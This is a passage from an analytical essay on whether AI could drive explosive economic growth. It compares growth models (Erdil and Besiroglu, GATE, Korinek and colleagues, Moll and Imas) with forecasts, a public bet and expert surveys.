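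David Roodman fitted a curve of this type, with random shocks, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In his central projection, output becomes infinite in 2047, which he treats as a sign of instability rather than a literal forecast. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson instead divides history into hunting, farming and industry, with the economy growing roughly 100 times as fast in each stage as in the one before. On that view, another stage might begin in which the economy grows much faster than it has under industry.

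In his debate with Matt Clancy, Tamay Besiroglu calls acceleration on the scale he expects from AI "something of a historical norm". Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that semi-endogenous growth theory explains both the earlier acceleration and its end. Growth sped up while extra output led to more people and more ideas, and stopped speeding up when population growth slowed. AI workers could restart the process because extra output can pay for more of them.

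The data are too unreliable to support strong conclusions. Population figures for most of the past 12,000 years are informed guesses, and estimates of early world output mostly multiply those guesses by an assumed income near subsistence. Ben Garfinkel made this objection in 2020. Even for England, which has unusually good records, Bouscasse and colleagues can only place productivity growth before 1600 between about −1 and 1 percent a decade. That range includes both zero and the very slow growth that Kremer's population figures imply for 1200–1500.

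Garfinkel also questioned whether one smooth curve describes the whole period. Long stretches of steady growth separated by a few jumps, each with its own causes, fit the data about as well. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge reasonable debate about the fit, but regard culture and institutions as corrections to the basic theory. If the stages were separate, there have been only two transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, which is too few to predict when a third will come.

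The long record may still suggest that growth could accelerate more quickly now than it did in the past. At 0.3 percent a year, British output per hour would have taken about 240 years to double, so the 50-year acceleration took only a fifth of a doubling time. A fifth of today's 35-year doubling time is seven years, which would be close to a sudden break. But there is little reason to expect all delays to shrink in that proportion. Building a power station doesn't become quicker just because the economy is growing faster, and children still take about 20 years to become adults.

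### Whether a frontier economy could grow by copying

The cases of fast growth since 1940 relied on idle workers, foreign technology or a natural resource. AI would have to give a frontier economy abilities that no country has yet. In the debate, Clancy accepts that past accelerations make another one more likely, but notes that economists don't usually attribute them to a sudden influx of intelligence.

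Besiroglu replies that AI workers are computations on chips, so spending more on hardware can quickly add more of them. Once someone has developed a capable AI system, every firm can run copies of it. A frontier economy would in effect lag behind the technology it already had, and could grow by catching up, as South Korea did with foreign technology.

This is a good reply for software, but South Korea also had working factories to study and established foreign suppliers to buy machines from. The first countries to use AI widely would have to find out for themselves how to organise a hospital or a construction firm around it. They would also have to compete with the rest of the world for chips and power stations. French cotton mills and electrified American factories improved quickly only after people worked out good designs that others could copy. AI could produce a similar delay followed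 by rapid growth.

How long such growth lasted would depend on the size of the gap. South Korea's acceleration added 6.3 percentage points a year. An acceleration of that size could last 11 years if full use of AI would double output, but less than three if it would raise output by only 20 percent, unless better AI kept widening the gap.

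## Models in which AI makes growth jump

In most models where AI makes growth jump, it does so mainly because investment can add workers, in the form of chips and data centres that run AI. The models' predictions of how fast growth would rise vary widely, largely because each model leaves out some of the reasons growth rates usually change slowly.

### Building workers

Erdil and Besiroglu give three reasons why AI that could do most human work might cause explosive growth of 30 percent a year or more. One is that higher output would pay for more research as well as more machines and AI workers. If people are no longer needed, growth accelerates when

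λ/(1 − φ) + β > 1

The first term is the return to research from the knowledge equation. β is the percentage by which output rises when machines and AI workers increase by 1 percent and knowledge stays the same. The first term is about 0.32 by Bloom and colleagues' estimates, so the condition holds if β exceeds 0.68. If doubling machines and AI workers doubles output, β is 1, well above that.

Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument works even if technology never improves. Output depends on workers, human or artificial, with an exponent of 0.7, and on all other capital, with an exponent of 0.3. A share *s* of output pays for more of both. They calculate that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than

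$150,000 × s^(10/7)

They assume that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and estimate that the hardware and electricity to match it would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy would need to invest only 20 percent of its output, which is normal for a Western country.

This result depends heavily on its inputs. If matching a brain took ten times as much computing, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the country would have to invest everything it produced. The calculation also leaves out wear, although its cost estimate assumes that AI chips last only three years. If a third of the AI hardware and 5 percent of other capital wore out each year, the necessary investment would rise from 20 to about 35 percent of output, though cheaper chips would lower it.

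A more serious problem is that AI workers in the formula can make up for a shortage of almost anything else. If 30 percent of investment went to ordinary capital, the fast-growing economy's factories, offices and power lines would be worth about ten weeks of output, compared with 2.5 years now. Each dollar of this capital would have to produce more than 12 times as much. If AI substituted less easily for ordinary capital, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 instead of 1, even free AI workers could raise output per dollar of that capital to only 3.3 times its current level. An economy investing 20 percent of its output would then grow by at most 22 percent a year, which is still extraordinarily fast.

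The third argument is that even a one-time gain in output could make growth jump temporarily. If automation raised output tenfold over ten years, growth would average 26 percent a year, even if bottlenecks then stopped output from rising further.

Erdil and Besiroglu then consider nine objections, including physical limits, slow automation, the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and people's preference for goods and services from other people. They think most of these are unlikely to be decisive, partly because critics rarely work out how much growth each obstacle would still allow. They take regulation more seriously, though they think it could prevent explosive growth only if countries cooperated for a long time. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but an estimate over that period is little guide to the next ten years.

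In his debate with Besiroglu, Clancy points out that ten years of 20 percent growth would equal about 90 years of normal progress, and he doubts that growth models are reliable so far outside past experience. In an interview with Epoch AI, Phil Trammell objects that the debate has relied too heavily on one family of models, in which only a shortage of researchers holds technology back.

### GATE and its missing investment

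Epoch AI's model, GATE, covers the whole world economy. In it, investment buys more chips and better AI, which takes over more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that with GATE's default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of all useful tasks. Growth passes 30 percent a year when AI can do somewhere between 50 and 70 percent of them.

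GATE does include weak links, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6, but automation happens so quickly that growth jumps anyway. By the weak-link formula, unlimited output of tasks that account for 30 percent of costs would raise total output by about 70 percent. Spread over 15 years, that gain would add 3.6 percentage points a year to growth, compared with nearly 20 if it came over three years.

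The default settings gave growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. They therefore tried adding three frictions:

- AI developers receive only part of the benefit of their research, so they invest less.
- Investors see a 50 percent chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30 percent of tasks.
- People whose tasks AI takes over can't move to other tasks.

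With all three, the world economy still grows by 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

GATE's weakest prediction is that, in its default simulation, the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. That is roughly what the world invests in everything. Adding the first two frictions lowers the share only to about 15 percent. Potlogea and Ho see the gap between predicted and actual investment partly as a sign that companies invest too little, since AI that could do all human work would replace about $50 trillion a year in wages. But they also admit that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. An error in the model seems the better explanation for much of the gap, because chip factories and power companies could not have supplied anything like $25 trillion of equipment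 in a year.

Potlogea and Ho note that sceptics criticise the model for leaving out the slow spread of technology, the robots needed for manual work and the market power of AI companies. Some AI researchers instead find it too cautious, because it has no general productivity growth and doesn't let AI software improve rapidly without more chips. These opposite errors need not cancel out. A model without adoption delays will tend to predict the jump too early, even if it is right that one will come.

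### How complicated human work is

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh treat how much work AI can eventually do as the main unknown. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task people can. In their model, tasks differ in complexity, and growing computing power lets machines do increasingly complex ones. The long-run outcome depends on whether there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do.

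Suppose computing power doubles every year. If each doubling automates 5 percent of the tasks people still do, people do 36 percent of the original tasks after 20 years, and some work always remains. If each doubling instead automates 5 percent of the original tasks, all of them are automated after 20 years. After five years, though, people do 77 percent of the tasks in the first case and 75 percent in the second, so early data would hardly distinguish the two cases.

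In the first case, wages may rise forever, because people always have enough work and more machines to help them. In the second, wages collapse at full automation, and growth then depends on how fast the economy can add machines. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces investment, leaving too many workers for the available capital. Korinek and Suh consider full automation within 20 years and, in a more aggressive scenario, within five. These timelines are assumptions, and the model does not include any delay between AI becoming able to do a task and firms using it.

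### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues include adoption and job search in their September 2026 model of the American economy. The Anthropic Institute published the model. The institute belongs to Anthropic, which develops Claude and would benefit if customers and investors expected AI to have large effects. Korinek and colleagues also use data on how people use Claude to estimate how much work AI already affects. But the model's formulas are public, one of its three scenarios shows only a small effect, and Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

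The model divides workers into two groups. The 62 percent in cognitive occupations, such as managers, teachers and office staff, do work that AI can affect. Everyone else, including electricians and cleaners, does work that it can't. The effect on productivity is roughly

gain in TFP = labour share × tasks AI could affect × how often people use it × gain per use

In the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. (The gain per use is a natural logarithm, so 0.45 means 57 percent more output.)

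| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI could affect in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
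| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and US GDP reaches $44 trillion. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark presented the GDP figure at the meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in October 2026. News reports have sometimes overstated how certain the scenario is and how much work AI does in it. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* notes that the figure is not a prediction, but describes AI as doing almost all knowledge work rather than almost half.

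The 15.4 percent is also the growth rate for a single year, while output is rising to a higher level. If AI went on to do all cognitive work with the same gain per use, GDP would be a little over twice its level without AI, according to the model's formulas. Growth could continue at the 2030 pace for about four more years before using up that gain. That pace could last longer only if AI kept improving at each task or learned to do physical work.

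### Where the extra capital comes from

Higher productivity accounts for less than half of the extra output in the extreme scenario. Total factor productivity is 13 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and most of the remaining increase comes from a capital stock that is 56 percent larger. Korinek agreed on the Clearer Thinking podcast that capital becomes the limiting factor once AI does the work of labour.

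In the model, each 1 percent rise in the rent on capital increases the amount of capital by 3 percent, but the model doesn't track the investment needed to provide it. Without AI, capital is worth 3.5 years of GDP, so a 56 percent increase would add capital worth about two years of GDP, or roughly $65 trillion. Nearly all of it would have to be added between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, at about $19 trillion a year. That is about 50 times the rate of American data-centre investment that Brandsaas and colleagues expected for mid-2026. Even the substantial scenario would require about 12 times that data-centre rate.

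Part of this requirement comes from treating AI servers like other capital, which earns 11.5 percent a year before depreciation. Servers wear out faster, so they have to earn more. If they earned 30 percent a year, about $25 trillion of servers could take the place of the $65 trillion of ordinary capital, but firms would need to keep replacing the servers.

Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a larger capital response than five years of saving at historical rates would allow. They argue that AI companies can raise money worldwide and build computing capacity in a year or two. But the largest American data-centre projects have taken nearly three years, and foreign investors can't remove shortages of memory chips or electricity. If capital responds only a third as strongly, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario in 2030 falls from 32 percent to 21 percent, and average wages are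 9 percent lower than without AI instead of nearly 10 percent higher.

### Why the other frictions matter less to growth

Workers who lose cognitive jobs in the model have to search for new ones, mostly in occupations where they have little experience. In normal times, a cognitive worker's search outside cognitive occupations is 17 percent as effective as a search within them. The extreme scenario lowers this to 4 percent, because so many people are looking at once for jobs that may not exist yet. Cognitive wages also adjust slowly, taking a year to close half the gap to the level at which everyone would be employed. As a result, 17.9 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed by 2030.

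These frictions have a much larger effect on who loses than on growth. If wages adjusted immediately, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 37 percent higher than without AI, and cognitive wages would be 42 percent lower. If wages hardly adjusted, GDP would be 29 percent higher and nearly a quarter of cognitive workers would be unemployed. The model probably understates how much the frictions reduce output, because workers in the model who change occupation are immediately as productive as those already there. It also leaves out the further job losses that could follow if unemployed people spend less.

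Faster research adds very little by 2030. The model sets the research budget as a share of GDP, so research spending rises when AI raises GDP. Under the knowledge equation, the extra spending in the extreme scenario would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10 percent, but most of that takes decades, and the stock is only 0.6 percent higher in 2030. Korinek and colleagues call this a lower bound because new ideas don't improve AI itself in their model. They include any self-improvement in the assumed gains from using AI instead.

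The model also leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops in 2030. This omission makes electricians and nurses' aides scarce in the extreme scenario and raises wages outside cognitive work by 34 percent. Good robots would raise output further and reduce those wages, but the economy would also have to build the robots.

### What each model leaves out

The table shows how each model treats five sources of inertia. "Kept" means the source slows growth in the model, and "weakened" means it slows growth much less than it has in the past.

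| Model | Building up capital | Spread of technology | Workers and laws | Weak links | Slow growth of knowledge | Peak growth and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, constant technology | Weakened | Left out | Left out | Left out | Kept | Over 30%, no date |
| GATE, default settings | Weakened | Left out | Left out | Kept | Kept outside AI | 23% in 2027, over 30% later |
| GATE, with frictions | Weakened | Left out | Workers kept, laws left out | Kept | Kept outside AI | 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, over 30% near full automation |
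| Korinek and Suh | Kept until full automation | Left out | Left out | Kept until full automation | Kept in the basic version | Depends on investment; full automation after 5 or 20 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Weakened | Kept, but fast | Workers kept, laws left out | Kept | Kept | 15.4% in the year to January 2030 |

The jumps in these models come from rapid automation and a great deal of new capital, and none depends on faster research outside AI. The models leave out legal obstacles to AI. Their early dates depend on firms adopting AI and building equipment far faster than they have in the past. Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation reaches explosive growth later because machines take over tasks more gradually in it.

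### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that growth theory permits such jumps. They show that even a modified Solow model produces one if machines can replace labour. They also expect AI's abilities to keep improving very rapidly. But they argue that growth of 10 percent or more within 10 to 15 years requires five assumptions to all be true, and they call 4–5 percent a much more reasonable baseline.

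If each assumption had a 70 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only 17 percent of the time. But the assumptions are related. AI that could quickly automate most of the economy could probably automate much research too, so the chance of all five holding would be higher than 17 percent.

The first assumption is fast automation across the whole economy. Judging by the models, automation would have to be fast but not complete. In GATE with frictions, growth reaches 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario it passes 15 percent without any automation of physical work. Moll and Imas have a stronger case on speed, because past technologies took much longer to spread than these models allow.

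They also assume that people keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. Much spending might instead shift to scarce materials, jobs too messy to automate, or what Imas calls the relational sector. He defined this on the Dwarkesh Podcast as goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. Even if that sector is large, double-digit growth is still possible. Suppose that over 15 years AI makes output unlimited in activities with 80 percent of costs, while output in the rest stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.3, total output doubles and growth averages 4.7 percent a year, as in Moll and Imas's baseline. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same automation raises output fivefold and growth averages 11 percent a year, in the double-digit range they doubt.

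Someone also has to buy the output, and firms have to invest to produce it. A post on Imas's website, *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, describes an imaginary island where people live on fish and coconuts. When machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers have no wages to spend, and the owners can eat only so much. In a real economy, owners of capital can buy many other things, invest in more machines or pay taxes that support everyone else. Growth can also be fast without a collapse in workers' total income. In the extreme scenario, labour income in 2030 is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, and nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital. The risk of too little demand is greater under full automation, when wages could disappear.

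The fourth assumption is that AI-assisted cyberattacks don't destroy a lot of economic value. This seems the least important of the five for growth. An attack that permanently destroyed 5 percent of output would lower growth once. If an economy would otherwise grow by 15 percent a year, attacks would have to destroy more than 4 percent of output every year to keep growth below 10 percent. But attacks could do more damage indirectly, by hitting an essential service such as electricity or by making firms afraid to use AI.

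Finally, Moll and Imas say that technology must improve explosively through AI automating research. This is necessary for growth to keep accelerating, but probably not for a decade of very fast growth. Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument includes no technological progress, and the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario includes very little technological progress from research by 2030.

Moll and Imas's list is therefore too strict in places. Their conclusion about timing still looks right, because models in which growth jumps without faster research require enormous investment and very rapid adoption.

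### The bet on 15 percent growth

Benjamin Moll has also bet on the outcome. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho put up $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's group wins if American GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033.

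At odds of four to one, the two sides break even if the probability of fast growth is 20 percent. Each side presumably thinks the true probability lies on its own side of that number, so 20 percent isn't a forecast they share. The fast-growth side might also need a higher probability before taking the bet, because it would win only when everyone was becoming much richer and the money mattered less.

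Moll could win the bet and still be wrong about double-digit growth, because the fast-growth side would lose even if GDP per person grew by 12 percent every year. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario would be just enough for that side to win.

### What economists and AI developers disagree about

Official forecasters expect hardly any change in growth. The newsletter article *AI's phony war?* contrasts their projections with the abundance that technology executives promise. Moll and Imas collect predictions from people in the AI industry.

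| Forecaster | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office and Federal Reserve | Under 2% | Next decade |
| Goldman Sachs | Just over 2% | Next decade |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | 4–5% | Next 10–15 years |
| Elon Musk, September 2026 | About 4%, perhaps more | 2027 |
| Elon Musk, December 2025 | At least 10% | Within 12–18 months |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–15% | No date |
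| Leopold Aschenbrenner, author of *Situational Awareness* | 30% or more is possible | Coming decade |
| Sholto Douglas, researcher at Anthropic | 100%, as Moll and Imas read him | 2030s |

The highest growth forecasts don't come from detailed calculations. Amodei himself has said there is no scientific way to work out such figures, according to e15's Czech article *Umělá inteligence nastupuje, ale k 15procentnímu růstu má daleko*, which also cites an IMF estimate that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth. Musk has already lowered his forecasts. NDTV Profit's *Triple-Digit US GDP Growth In 5 Years* (2025) reports his prediction of double-digit growth by mid-2027. Nine months later he guessed 4 percent for 2027, according to The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*.

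Forecasts that sound small can also imply a large rise in growth. An Oxford academic argues in The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) that AI will have little effect on care, construction and hospitality. If it doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about a fifth of the economy, output would rise by "only" 20 percent. Spread over a decade, that would add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, almost enough to double American growth per person.

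These forecasts might differ because people expect different things from AI, or because they expect the economy to respond differently to the same AI. The best evidence comes from a survey by Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and colleagues, who asked people to forecast growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) and 401 members of the public. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the experts expected significant advances in AI by 2030.

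*How fast is AI going to develop?* reports that the groups gave fairly similar probabilities to the three scenarios, although the AI experts and the public expected somewhat faster progress than the superforecasters. With moderate progress, the groups expected AI to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. Even with rapid progress, only people in the AI industry expected growth above 4 percent. So the groups still disagreed widely about AI's economic effects when they all had to assume the same progress.

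In the Anthropic Institute's own survey, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do various tasks, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. They didn't ask about economic growth, but put the answers into their model, which gave a median growth rate of 5.3 percent in 2030. That is higher than the public in Karger's survey expected even with rapid AI progress. The samples and questions differ, but here too the model seems to give higher growth than people with similar beliefs about AI expect when asked directly.

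Economists who doubt that growth will jump often accept that AI is powerful. Frey blames a bottleneck that AI creates and that earlier digital tools largely avoided. Nicholas Bloom pointed out in an older poll of economists, the Kent Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth*, that growth had slowed since the 1950s despite many amazing innovations. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle criticises the Anthropic Institute's approach. She argues that most economic studies of AI calculate how much more people could produce without asking what they would want the extra output for.

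Beliefs about AI's capability still matter. In the Anthropic Institute's model, the productivity gain depends on the share of tasks AI could affect, how often people use it, and the gain per use. The product of these three inputs is 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, and each input contributes about a third of the difference. The share of tasks depends on what AI can do, how often people use it depends on the economy, and the gain per use depends on both.

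Current data can't show who is right. The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027. The difference should appear in the amount of work people hand over to AI and the speed of investment before it appears in GDP, because the extreme scenario requires both to rise enormously within three and a half years.
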